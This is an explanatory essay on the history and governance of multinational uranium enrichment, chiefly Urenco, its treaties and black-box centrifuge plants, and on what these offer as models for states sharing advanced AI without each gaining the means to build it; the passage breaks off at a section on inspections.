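# Multinational nuclear fuel-cycle centres and Urenco as models for sharing AI

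## Why states share enrichment plants, and what this has to do with AI

A multinational fuel-cycle centre is a plant that several states own or oversee together instead of each having its own. It carries out one of the sensitive steps in making or handling nuclear fuel, which are enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel to extract its plutonium, and storing the resulting material. Governments have debated such centres since 1946 and have built a few. The best known belong to Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German owners that enriches uranium in all three countries. Most proposals for further centres aim to let many states run nuclear power stations while few hold the means of making bomb material. Some people who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed this idea, proposing that states share the use of advanced AI systems without each gaining the ability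 to build or run them.

### One plant, two products

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Common power reactors need about 3.5 per cent and weapons customarily about 93 per cent, according to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005). The report is by an expert group that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, convened under its former head of safeguards, Bruno Pellaud.

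A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a cylinder at high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas nearer the centre, which is now slightly richer in uranium-235, passes to the next machine. One centrifuge achieves very little, so operators connect many of them in cascades. Enrichment companies state their capacity and sell their service in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort needed to enrich uranium.

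Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into the early stages. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 800 of the others leaves 7 in 200, or 3.5 per cent, which is enough for reactor fuel. Removing another 192 leaves 7 in 8, close to what a weapon needs. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and separative work does not fall in exact proportion to the atoms removed, but the pattern is the same. The IAEA group calculated that uranium at reactor level has already had six-tenths of the separative work that weapons-grade material requires. At 20 per cent, a level that research reactors use, the figure is nine-tenths.

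A bomb programme also does not need a commercial-size plant. The group wrote that, if cost were no concern, the centrifuges needed to make enough material for one weapon would fit in a good-sized office conference room, and that the operators of an existing plant might need only a few months to make that much if nobody stopped them.

Inspectors can tell fuel production from weapons work, though partly by indirect means. At centrifuge plants that declare an enrichment of 5 per cent or less, they check the flows and stocks of uranium outside the cascade halls. They also enter the halls at short notice to look around, measure radiation and take samples, since stray particles of uranium show how far it has been enriched. Owners guard their centrifuges as trade secrets, and the inspectorates prefer to keep their staff from learning anything that would help someone build one.

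### The right to enrich

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) counts five members as nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a device before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty does not exclude enrichment from that right, and the IAEA group concluded from the article's wording and negotiating history that a state in good standing may legally run every stage of the fuel cycle by itself.

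A non-weapon state may therefore build a centrifuge plant, declare it, admit inspectors and lawfully come close to being able to make a bomb. It may also leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal after the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, and by early 2005 the UN Security Council had not acted on the announcement. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, warned that a state with a complete fuel cycle could produce a weapon "within a matter of months" of breaking its commitments. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) traces the modern debate to this warning.

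Governments could in principle close the gap by requiring all enrichment to take place in multinational plants. The group thought this would change the bargain of the NPT. States without nuclear weapons would probably agree only if the rule bound every state, including the nuclear powers, and came after further steps towards disarmament. Without such a rule, a shared plant has to attract its members, so the benefits it offers them matter as much as the proliferation it prevents.

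### International ownership from 1946 to 1987

The idea was much more ambitious at first. In March 1946 a board of consultants to the American State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The board had set out to design a good inspection system but gave up on inspection as the main safeguard. Peaceful and military work follow the same course for much of the way, so an inspector of national plants ends up judging intentions. One plant of the kind then in use, which pumped gas through porous barriers, would need some 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. As long as nations ran such plants in rivalry, each would suspect the others and so have a motive to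 cheat.

The board proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the world's uranium mines, its enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Nations and private firms would keep the safer activities, such as medical tracers, small research reactors and power stations whose fuel could not easily be used in bombs. If only the Authority could own an enrichment plant, nobody would have to find out what a national plant was for, because its existence would be a violation and would warn other nations. The board also wanted the Authority to place its plants and stocks so as to keep a strategic balance among nations.

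Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. It failed over the order of steps. Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, recounts that the United States would destroy its bombs only after international control was in place, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and objected that inspections would threaten its sovereignty. Smith (1946), in an American diplomatic telegram, reported that the Soviet Union instead proposed banning the making and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks. No later arrangement has had the monopoly that the board wanted. Each has therefore lacked the warning that a monopoly would have provided, because a new national plant is not evidence of its purpose when states may lawfully build one.

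Seven years later, in his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect uranium and fissile material from national stockpiles and distribute it, under safeguards, for peaceful use. Governments created the IAEA but restricted its right to hold nuclear material so tightly that, according to Berkhout, the agency never used that right. Technology spread through bilateral deals instead. Glaser describes the American programme as a way to win allies and export markets, soon in competition with a Soviet version and then with Canadian, British, French and German suppliers. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

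India's test prompted a run of international studies, most of them about plutonium:

- From 1975 to 1977 the IAEA examined regional fuel-cycle centres. It expected them to cut the cost of the main services by a factor of two to three for many countries with small programmes, but foresaw trouble over technology transfer, physical protection and obstruction by the host.
- The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from 1977 to 1980 and eventually drew in 66 countries, found no type of fuel cycle inherently superior for non-proliferation. Its members also concluded that technical fixes would not make up for weak political arrangements.
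- An expert group on international plutonium storage, at work from 1978 to 1982, split over whether the IAEA could refuse to return plutonium that a state had deposited if the agency doubted its intended use.
- The IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply met from 1980 to 1987 and could not agree on principles for nuclear trade or on back-up arrangements for emergencies.

Accounts of why these efforts failed differ in emphasis. The IAEA group mainly blamed disagreement over the commitments a state must make before it could take part. Berkhout, writing about the regional centres, emphasises the market. Forecasts of reprocessing growth proved wrong within two years, and contracts in 1978 and 1979 showed that British and French plants could serve customers worldwide for decades. The two explanations are compatible, because states whose needs a supplier already meets have little reason to accept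 conditions, and states that distrust the suppliers dislike the conditions most.

These studies had barely covered enrichment, because few people then expected it to spread. That view changed with the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and changed further when investigators exposed the network of A.Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's enrichment programme. The network had passed enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In 2003 ElBaradei revived the idea of multinational control, and in June 2004 he appointed Pellaud's group.

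### The expert group of 2005

Pellaud's group reported in February 2005, and the IAEA circulated its report as INFCIRC/640. The members served in a personal capacity and did not all agree that multinational arrangements were desirable. They compared each option with an ordinary national plant under inspection, using two criteria. *Assurance of non-proliferation* is how far the arrangement lowers the risk that someone makes weapons. *Assurance of supply* is how confident a state relying on the arrangement can be of getting its fuel, which depends on the credibility of the guarantees, price, public acceptance, and the safety and security of the plant.

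An arrangement that does well on one test often does badly on the other. If existing suppliers simply promise to serve everyone, for example, no sensitive knowledge spreads, but the worried customer still depends on the governments it trusts least. The group listed advantages and drawbacks for both tests and did not attempt a systematic ranking.

The group sorted the options into three types. In the first, plant ownership doesn't change, and states receive guarantees of supply from the enrichment companies, a consortium of governments or the IAEA, which might run a fuel bank. In return, a customer would give up building its own plant, at least for the length of the contract. The second type converts existing national plants to multinational ownership and management. The third builds new joint plants, for which the group had two working precedents, Urenco and the French-based consortium Eurodif.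 Any of these can give partners more or less access to the machines, and the group distinguished four levels: full access, the skill to assemble and maintain the machines, the skill to operate them, and no access.

Against the non-proliferation test the group set five risks:

- *Diversion*: someone inside the plant removes nuclear material for weapons use. Staff from several countries make this harder, the group assumed, provided that they do not collude.
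- *Theft*: outsiders take the material. Good guarding at a few shared sites beats thin guarding at many.
- *Spread of technology*: designs or skills reach people who should not have them. This risk grows with the partners' access.
- *Secret parallel programmes*: the host builds a hidden plant, and the declared one provides cover through its trained staff, its purchasing and the uranium traces that it leaves.
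- *Breakout*: the host expels the foreign staff, leaves the NPT and runs the plant for itself.

Here too, putting foreign engineers in the control room guards against diversion but also teaches them the technology if they did not already know it. Pellaud conceded in the March 2005 IAEA Bulletin that multinational centres, like national ones, are vulnerable to breakout, although he thought that partners' intertwined activities offered better protection. His group added that secret programmes and breakout are mainly a worry when the host does not already have the technology.

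### Use and means in AI

The group noted that, over two years, one nuclear power station in Finland bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. Its owners had the *benefit* of enrichment, the use of what the technology produces, and did not need the *capability*, the power to make enriched uranium without a supplier's consent.

AI permits a similar split. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. Running the model also takes computing power, which means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity they need. Training a leading model from scratch takes far more computing power. A state that has the weights and enough computing power can run the model whether or not its developer approves. Under hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and the user only sends inputs and receives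 outputs.

Hosted access resembles a fuel contract, and holding the weights along with the chips to run them resembles owning a plant, but the comparison is inexact in important ways. Someone who steals enriched uranium gets a fixed amount of material and no means of making more, while someone who copies a model's weights has the working model. Delivered fuel also stays with the customer and can run a reactor for a year or longer, whereas a provider can end hosted access immediately. Breakout is a closer parallel, since a government could seize a data centre on its territory that holds a shared model.

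The nuclear record may help to answer whether states can use advanced AI without having the means to make it, on terms they would accept. Nuclear policy has produced five answers to its own version of this question. Advocates of joint ownership hold that states which own and run plants together will watch one another and keep one another supplied. Others would seal the technology, so that a host can operate centrifuges without seeing their design. A third approach gives partners shares in a plant and a claim on its output, but leaves the technology with one state. A fourth would have suppliers withhold enrichment technology from states that do not meet set conditions, however the plant is owned. Finally, some governments maintain that a state should be able to enrich uranium itself, because no supplier's promise is worth as much as a plant of its own.

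## The case for joint ownership: Urenco and its governments' Joint Committee

Advocates of joint ownership usually point to Urenco, which has supplied uranium enrichment for more than 50 years. Its legal basis is a treaty that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970.

Each of the three countries was already developing gas centrifuges. An annex to the treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), lists the governments, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, three German companies, and a Dutch foundation and a Dutch company as holders of the existing patents and know-how. Urenco's founders therefore pooled a technology that all of them were already working on. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an agreement among states that can each already train advanced models,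 which is different from giving access to states that cannot.

### Three programmes into one

The main motive was commercial. According to the IAEA expert group of 2005, each country could have secured its own supply of enriched uranium with a national programme, but not at a competitive cost. By sharing the expense of development and operation, the three hoped to supply their own power stations first and then sell abroad. In the treaty's preamble, they also said that they expected rapid growth in nuclear power and wanted a substantial enrichment industry in Europe.

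The group wrote that preventing proliferation was not an explicit reason for founding Urenco, but that the three governments believed joint management and political oversight would keep the technology and the material from spreading. Building an enrichment plant in West Germany was politically sensitive at the time, so the first German-owned capacity was built in the Netherlands, in a plant with Dutch and German owners and an international team of operators.

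Merging the programmes took much longer than signing the treaty. The partners had planned to develop a single centrifuge, but each had already spent heavily on its own design. In 1974 they agreed to continue separately until they could tell which design best suited new joint plants. They had also planned to hold equal shares in every plant. By the mid-1970s they disagreed about when to build and how to sell, so the host country put up two-thirds of the investment and the others the remaining third. The host's share later rose to 90 per cent.

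Through the late 1970s and the 1980s, Urenco was in practice a partnership of three national companies, each able to design and make centrifuges and to build and run a plant. It became a single international organisation only when it restructured in 1993. The group's 2005 report describes the division of labour that followed, with plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany.

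### The Treaty of Almelo

The treaty came into force on 19 July 1971, and Urenco registered as an English company six weeks later. The three founders are still the only parties, according to the entry for *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process* in the Dutch government's treaty register.

Under Article I, the three states work together on enriching uranium by centrifuge and on making the centrifuges, and they promote joint companies to do both commercially. Each state has the right to take part on equal terms, either directly or through a commercial body it nominates, so German utilities can own shares in Urenco while the German government owns none.

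Article II places a Joint Committee over the companies. Each government sends one representative with one vote, and the committee takes all its decisions unanimously. The chair rotates among the states every year. The companies must carry out any directive the committee issues within its remit.

Under Article III, no party may exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a new research programme with a commercial aim must first offer it to the joint company, which has four months to accept. If the company declines, the government may go ahead, but it must then offer the company the results before using them itself.

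Article III also contains an assurance of supply. The joint companies must use their best endeavours to fill every enrichment order from customers in the three countries, even if they have to build new capacity. If the companies are short of money, the customer's country can turn this into a firm obligation by agreeing to provide the missing money. An ordinary foreign customer, by contrast, has only its contract and the goodwill of the supplier's government.

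Article V and a long annex set the rules on secrecy. Each state must protect shared classified material as it protects its own, and never below a minimum that all three have agreed. A state that receives a classified document may not lower its classification without the consent of the state that produced it. Visitors to restricted areas need written accreditation from their own authorities, sent in advance. Only the state where a leak or theft happens investigates and prosecutes it, though its partners may submit evidence and must be told the outcome. These rules were already in force when A. Q. Khan took centrifuge know-how from the Dutch programme in the 1970s.

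In Article VI the three states undertake, jointly and separately, that nothing arising from the collaboration will help any non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire nuclear weapons. The definition of a non-nuclear-weapon state expressly includes the parties, so it covers Germany and the Netherlands. But it excludes Britain, which tested its first weapon before the 1967 cut-off date. The article also bars the joint companies from producing weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons or other explosives, but it does not mention fuel for naval reactors.

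Safeguards under Article VII rely mostly on existing inspection and accounting systems. In 1970 these were run by Euratom (the European Community's nuclear agency), the British government (Britain was then outside Euratom), and the IAEA, under whatever agreements each state had with it. Representatives of the three governments also visit one another to check that the procedures work.

Since July 1981 any party has been able to leave on one year's notice under Article XV, but Article XVII keeps the rules on secrecy, weapons and safeguards in force until the parties agree on provisions for continuing them. By contrast, a state can leave the NPT on three months' notice, and its safeguards agreement under that treaty then lapses. A government determined to make weapons could ignore the rules that Article XVII keeps in force, but its partners would have a clear legal complaint from the first day.

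### What the committee decides and what it leaves alone

The committee's main powers, most of them in Article II, cover:

- transfers of centrifuge information outside the three countries, and licences to use it there;
- exports of equipment and material, including enriched uranium;
- the sites of major plants;
- the ownership of the joint companies, and any change in it;
- classification, security and safeguards;
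- the terms on which other states might join in the work, on which it advises the governments;
- questions from the companies about what the treaty means.

The expert group added the suitability of customers to this list. Until Urenco had built its first 350,000 SWU of annual capacity, about one-fiftieth of what it has now, the committee also approved contract clauses with major financial consequences.

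The company handles the rest. According to Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025*, the board approves the business plan, the budget, major investments and senior appointments, and the committee has no part in day-to-day operations. Executives meet the committee from time to time. Managers and shareholders judge whether a project will make money.

Ownership and supervision are therefore separate. The German government votes on the committee but owns no shares, and Germany's third of the company belongs to two utilities that have no vote there. The British and Dutch governments both own shares and vote. In principle, the shareholders could sell every share and the three governments would still control the technology, an idea that came under pressure in 2013.

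### A plant in a fourth country

Urenco has built in the United States, which is outside the treaty, so the procedure for building in such a country has been used in practice.

Urenco starts by looking for a site, partners and customers, and judging whether the plant would be profitable. In the American case it formed a venture with local utilities, Louisiana Energy Services. It cannot yet send the drawings or the machines, because they are classified, or show regulators the classified details they need to license the plant. The Joint Committee must first approve the site, the transfer of information, the right to use it and the export of the centrifuges.

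The committee also considers an agreement with the host government. Under Article IX, the three states must conclude any such agreement jointly, and international safeguards must apply in the new country. If the British, German or Dutch representative votes no on any of these points, the project stops, however good the business case is.

The three governments agreed, and signed the Treaty of Washington with the United States in July 1992. The treaty extended the Almelo conditions to the American plant, and the arrangements also controlled classified information flowing back from the plant to Urenco. Commercial questions remained after the governments consented, and the plant, in New Mexico, started operating only in 2010.

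### The attempted sale of 2013

British interest in selling became serious in 2009, when Prime Minister Gordon Brown included Urenco in a £16 billion sale of public assets, according to World Nuclear News' *UK decides on Urenco sale*. In April 2013 the government confirmed that it would go ahead. Its *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer* acknowledged that all the shareholders and the German government would have to agree. The German utilities, RWE and E.ON, had wanted to sell for more than a decade, and Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power made them more determined.

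The Netherlands was more reluctant to sell than the other owners. In 2012 it still wanted to keep the existing owners, for security and non-proliferation reasons (Hibbs and Rengifo, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, 2013). It changed its position on 23 May 2013, citing changes it expected among the other shareholders, and made any sale conditional on safeguards for non-proliferation, nuclear safety and security of supply (Dutch government, *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco*, 2013). Dutch officials also expected a better price if all the shares were sold at once, since the buyer would then control the company.

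To protect those interests, the Dutch government wanted the Almelo governments to keep powers that would override those of the new owners. Hibbs and Rengifo list them:

- oversight of Urenco's compliance with the treaties, of new enrichment contracts and of radioactive waste disposal;
- a role in appointing directors, and the right to dismiss any who exposed the company to proliferation, safety or supply risks;
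- approval of each shareholder and the size of its holding, with the option of removing its voting rights;
- a veto over later share sales, and approval of any change in the company's structure.

Representatives of the British and German sellers, and some interested buyers, told the Dutch that new owners would find these terms unpalatable. Press reports had mentioned possible buyers in Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and some estimates valued the company at around $15 billion. An investor paying that much would expect to choose the directors and to be free to sell.

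Hibbs and Rengifo thought that a sale was unlikely to spread the technology. Governments guard Urenco's secrets, and new shareholders would have no seat on the committees that control them. A foreign owner also could not obtain a plant for its own country without the consent of all three governments. Hibbs and Rengifo still recommended a new agreement setting out the governments' rights and duties in more detail. On this view, many of the powers that the Dutch wanted would have duplicated protections already in the treaty. The Dutch position makes more sense if the worry is that large private owners from outside the three countries would spend years pressing for looser oversight. Hibbs and Rengifo accepted that such pressure was possible, though they expected it to fail.

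Germany later moved towards the Dutch position. According to a digest by the WISE Uranium Project, which follows the uranium industry, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported in February 2015 that the German government also planned to reserve the right to intervene in company decisions and dismiss directors. No sale went through, and the shares have the same owners as in 2013. It is hard to say how much the conditions contributed to this. They would at least have made the shares worth less to a buyer, and only a consensus of the three governments could have removed the conditions.

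### Owners, plants and capacity today

According to Urenco's annual report for 2025, the British and Dutch governments each own a third of the shares through holding companies, and E.ON and RWE hold the remaining third in equal parts. Urenco has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico. Together they have a capacity of 17.2 million separative work units (SWU) a year and serve more than 50 customers in over 20 countries. In 2005, before the American plant existed, capacity was about 6 million SWU.

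The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) puts annual capacity at 5.1 million SWU at Almelo and 3.6 million at Gronau as of January 2025, and 4.9 million at Eunice as of 2023. All three plants are expanding. Urenco announced another American plant in June 2026 and now expects to add 4.6 million SWU of capacity by 2036, according to its *Interim Financial Statements* (2026). Its order book was worth €27.3 billion at the end of June and extends into the 2040s.

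Urenco is also moving to higher enrichment levels. At the end of 2025 Eunice began making uranium enriched above the usual 5 per cent, up to a limit of 10 per cent. Urenco plans to offer enrichment of up to 19.75 per cent at Capenhurst from 2031, for new types of reactor. Enriching uranium to that level takes most of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade, but the product still counts as low-enriched, and nothing in Article VI prohibits making it.

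### How far the favourable verdict holds

The expert group concluded from Urenco's history up to 2005 that the multinational concept "can be made to work successfully". It called Urenco a good management model because governments and managers decided separate matters, and found that this separation had never disrupted the company's industrial work. With strong oversight of technology and staff, effective safeguards and a division of expertise among countries, such an arrangement could lower the risk of proliferation and make breakout by one state "extremely difficult".

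The group thought Urenco's model suited partners who had already developed their own know-how. Where most partners had not, it preferred Eurodif, in which France alone held the sensitive technology. The group also listed the difficulties of international management among the drawbacks of new joint plants, citing Urenco as its example.

The group judged that if a member left, a new national organisation could take over the plant on its territory and keep it running. It would struggle to make centrifuges for new capacity and to restart research, because part of that expertise would be in the other countries. That would hinder a state that wanted to expand or modernise over several years. It would do less to stop a breakout using existing machines, since the group estimated that a working plant could produce enough material for a bomb within a few months. In the short run, the obstacles would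 be inspectors, foreign colleagues and the partners' reaction. None of this has been tested, because no member has tried to leave. The division of expertise also dates only from the 1993 restructuring, so Urenco ran for two decades without it.

Requiring unanimity works well to limit the sharing of secrets, because any one government can refuse. Hibbs and Rengifo quote a European enrichment expert who predicted that if a shareholder tried to sway the committees on a security matter, "the Netherlands would say no". They also note that Britain and Germany quickly ratified the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, which let a French company share ownership of the centrifuge technology, while the Dutch parliament debated it for two years.

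But the partners need the same three votes to raise the common minimum for security, amend the treaty or change the ownership. A cautious state can tighten its own security, but it cannot make the others follow. Disputes about the treaty go to the committee, then to the governments, and then to an arbitration panel that can decide by majority. However, any other party may block arbitration on security grounds, and the most serious disputes among these partners are likely to be about security.

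Each new member with an equal vote would make agreement harder, and the three governments have not added one. When France joined the technology business, the governments created a separate committee of four governments to supervise it and left the Joint Committee unchanged.

Outsiders see little of how the committee uses its powers. The treaty does not require it to publish votes, minutes or reasons, and *Governance*, a page on Urenco's website, describes what the committee considers but does not report any decisions. Approved projects lead to public treaties and plants, but a proposal that one government refuses in private may leave no public trace. Hibbs and Rengifo mention occasions when one or more of the governments had misgivings about a prospective foreign partner, but do not name the partners. Without a record of refusals, outsiders cannot tell how strict the committee has been or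 how often it has come close to deadlock. There are obvious reasons to keep centrifuge designs secret, but it is less clear why the committee could not publish a list of its decisions with the technical details removed.

In July 2026 the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) reported a British request that raises questions about the limits of the treaty. Britain, already one of Urenco's owners and supervisors, would also become a military customer. Article VI rules out weapons-grade uranium for bombs, but its wording does not exclude naval fuel. Article IV may matter more because it allows a state to use information received under the treaty only for the purposes of the collaboration, unless the parties agree otherwise. If British military enrichment drew on centrifuge knowledge from the partnership, Germany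 and the Netherlands would have grounds to insist that Britain obtain their consent.

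## The case for sealing the technology: black-box plants and later partners

Urenco's founders pooled a technology that each already had, but the American and French firms that came later got centrifuge plants on narrower terms. Three further treaties and a separate company keep the design of the machines from the firms that operate them. In such a "black box" plant, the operator feeds in uranium and electricity and takes out enriched uranium without learning how the machines are built.

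Sealing addresses the IAEA expert group's concern that technology spreads as partners gain access to the machines. If the maker seals the machines, it can put a plant in another country while only a few more people learn the design. But the operator then depends on the maker for every new machine, and inspectors have to check a plant that they may not freely examine.

| Treaty | Parties | Signed | In force | Subject |
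|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Britain, Germany, Netherlands, United States | July 1992 | February 1995 | Urenco's first American plant |
| Cardiff | Britain, Germany, Netherlands, France | July 2005 | July 2006 | The company that holds the centrifuge design |
| Paris | All five | February 2011 | January 2012 | Later American plants using the same machines |

### The United States: letting some secrets in

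To license Urenco's American plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed some of its classified details. The four governments first signed a stopgap, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Protection of Information transferred into the United States of America* (1990), to cover the project's early phase. The Treaty of Washington followed in 1992 but did not enter into force until 1 February 1995, according to the Dutch treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Agreement regarding the establishment, construction and operation of a Uranium Enrichment installation* (1992).

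The treaty does not actually forbid the transfer of the design. Its text, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), the German law approving it, provides for the transfer of centrifuge technology to the American venture so that it can build and run the plant. The definition of that technology includes know-how and whatever the equipment itself reveals. The protection lies in the rules on handling:

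- Classified information goes first to the NRC, which must protect it at least as well as the European governments did and, as under the Treaty of Almelo, may not downgrade it without their side's consent.
- Only people whom the American or European security authorities have authorised may see it.
- The technology may leave the United States only for another party to the treaty.
- The American government may use the information only for the purposes of the treaty, and must tell its partners without delay if any goes missing.

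The treaty thus leaves it to the governments and Urenco to decide how much of the design crosses the Atlantic.

### France and the Enrichment Technology Company

France was a harder case commercially because Areva competed with Urenco for enrichment contracts, and both firms meant to go on competing. Areva, the French nuclear company whose fuel business is now called Orano, wanted to replace its ageing plant, which pumped gas through porous barriers, with centrifuges as soon as possible. Buying the machines directly from Urenco would have made Areva dependent on its rival, while getting the design would have given a second enrichment company the secrets.

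Their answer was to take the design out of Urenco's hands. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), the published text of the Treaty of Cardiff, sets out the arrangement, which works as follows:

1. The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco and Areva own in equal halves, does the research, designs the centrifuges and makes them.
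2. ETC supplies machines to Urenco and Areva. Each firm runs its own plants and sells enrichment in competition with the other.
3. What the plants learn flows back. The governments must help ETC to obtain any centrifuge technology that arises in a plant using its machines, and patents from ETC's own research belong to ETC.
4. The British, Dutch, German and French governments supervise ETC through the Quadripartite Committee, in which each has one vote and every decision needs all four.

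Areva owns half of ETC but may not see its secrets. Under Article VII(2), the governments must ensure that ETC's present and future shareholders "shall not, by reason of such shareholding", have access to classified information. The rule also applies to Urenco and to indirect shareholders, such as anyone who bought shares in Urenco. Hibbs and Rengifo report that the European Commission, for antitrust reasons, also required the shareholders to keep their commercial data from ETC's managers.

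Sources disagree on who owns the older know-how. Hibbs and Rengifo write that Urenco transferred it to ETC, which now owns and controls it, but the preamble to the Treaty of Paris describes it as licensed to ETC. The difference would matter if ETC broke up, because a licensor could reclaim what it had licensed. It matters little in daily operation, since ETC holds the design either way.

The Treaty of Cardiff gave France, as a fourth state, access to part of the classified technology but kept it from the shareholder companies that profit from it. French citizens may see classified information on the same terms as British, Dutch or German citizens, who must have a clearance from their national agency and a need to know. People from other countries need the committee's agreement. France also has a government representative on the committee and an agency that receives and protects classified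 documents.

The Quadripartite Committee decides on transfers of ETC's technology outside the four countries, licences to use it there, changes in the control of ETC, the sites of its factories and questions of secrecy. It has no say over which customers buy enriched uranium, and its remit is narrower than that of the three-government Joint Committee, which still supervises Urenco. In return for accepting the seal, the operators were promised a supply of centrifuges. Nothing in the treaty may hinder Urenco or Areva from obtaining as many centrifuges as they certify that they need, and the governments must ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries. Areva also owns half of ETC, which an ordinary customer would not.

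France accepted two obligations that the NPT does not impose on a nuclear-weapon state. Plants on its territory that use ETC's technology may not make weapons-grade uranium for explosives, and they must remain under IAEA safeguards. The treaty runs for 30 years, until mid-2036, and then renews every ten years unless a government gives at least a year's notice. As under the Treaty of Almelo, the rules on peaceful use, inspection and secrecy still apply after a withdrawal.

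### The Treaty of Paris: secrets in both directions

Areva then wanted its own American plant, at Idaho Falls. The Treaty of Washington covered only Urenco's plant, and France was not a party to it. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), the text of the Treaty of Paris, extended similar terms to any later American plant that Urenco or Areva owns and equips with ETC centrifuges. Urenco's existing plant at Eunice stayed under the older treaty. Areva's project was still pending when Hibbs and Rengifo wrote in 2013, and Areva never built the plant. By its definition, the Treaty of Paris would cover the second American plant that Urenco announced in June 2026 if that plant is separate from Eunice and uses ETC centrifuges.

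Much of the treaty concerns information leaving the United States. Data produced by a European centrifuge on American soil can count as Restricted Data, a category of nuclear secrets defined in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Urenco's engineers in Europe might then be barred from seeing how their own machines performed. The Treaty of Washington already had an annex for such data. The annex to the Treaty of Paris sets out a full procedure, which rests on the idea that the Europeans may have the data if it teaches them nothing new:

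- ETC, with Urenco or Areva, writes a *Technology Guide* for each plant, which the American government has to accept. It lists the classified data that they expect the plant to produce, including the extreme values and the types of breakdown that they have met elsewhere.
- Before data goes to a European, an American citizen approved by the NRC and working for the plant checks that it falls within the guide.
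- If it does not, the plant holds it back and the American government assesses it. Officials may consult the Europeans, without disclosing the data, so that they can try to show that they already know it.
- NRC staff audit a broad random sample of what was sent, once a year or at some other regular interval.
- If the data proves to be new, the Europeans do not get it unless the governments conclude a separate agreement under American law.

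The procedure also separates the companies from one another. If data is familiar to ETC but new to Areva, ETC may receive it but may not show it to French nationals. The negotiators thought a transfer of really new data was a "remote possibility". The annex notes that the procedure has a practical limit, because staff of ETC, Urenco or Areva may be working in the plant as technical support and could see data before anyone had checked it.

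Duties to report leaks are unequal. The Americans must tell their partners about any loss in the United States of classified information covered by the treaty. The European agency must tell the Americans about a loss elsewhere only if the information came from the United States. An American regulator could therefore be guarding a design without knowing that it had already leaked in Europe.

### What the operator sees

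The term "black box" describes how the companies work in practice and appears in neither the Cardiff nor the Paris text. Hibbs and Rengifo wrote in 2013 that all the plants in Europe and the United States with ETC's technology were black boxes in principle, because the technology inside them was not available to Urenco or Areva as operators. A security working group that reports to the Quadripartite Committee regularly discusses how to protect information with ETC's managers.

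They also described "gray" areas, where ETC had shared a limited amount of classified information in separate compartments. Some went to nuclear regulators who needed assurance that a plant was safe, and some to people who assemble a plant's centrifuges. In the United States, the recipients were a small number of staff at the NRC and at Urenco's American subsidiary. These exceptions are hard to avoid, because a regulator cannot license a machine on the maker's word alone and someone has to assemble it.

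The Technology Guides in the Paris annex indicate what other information an operator handles, including numerical operating conditions, performance, equipment faults and the information contained in failed centrifuges. An operator with this information knows how well the machines work, how they break and how to keep a plant running. The seal withholds how to design and make the machines, which a state would need to know to build its own plant. Failed centrifuges are a particular weak point because even a broken machine is a sample of the design, so the Cardiff definition of classified information includes information embodied in equipment.

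Sealing, like Urenco's division of expertise, offers less protection against a quick breakout, because a host that seized a plant would already have working machines. The host would struggle to replace them as they failed or to build a hidden plant of the same type. How long it could keep the seized plant running would depend on how many spare machines were in the country and how reliable the installed ones were.

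Urenco's later partners, the United States and France, were nuclear-weapon states with enrichment industries of their own, and the United States had been building a government centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, in the early 1980s. Eunice shows that a sealed plant can work as a business, but the American and French plants provide almost no evidence about whether the seal would hold against a determined host that had no centrifuge technology.

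### Inspecting machines that inspectors may not examine

Inspectors now enter cascade halls at short notice, but it took the IAEA years to obtain that access from operators who wanted to protect their designs.

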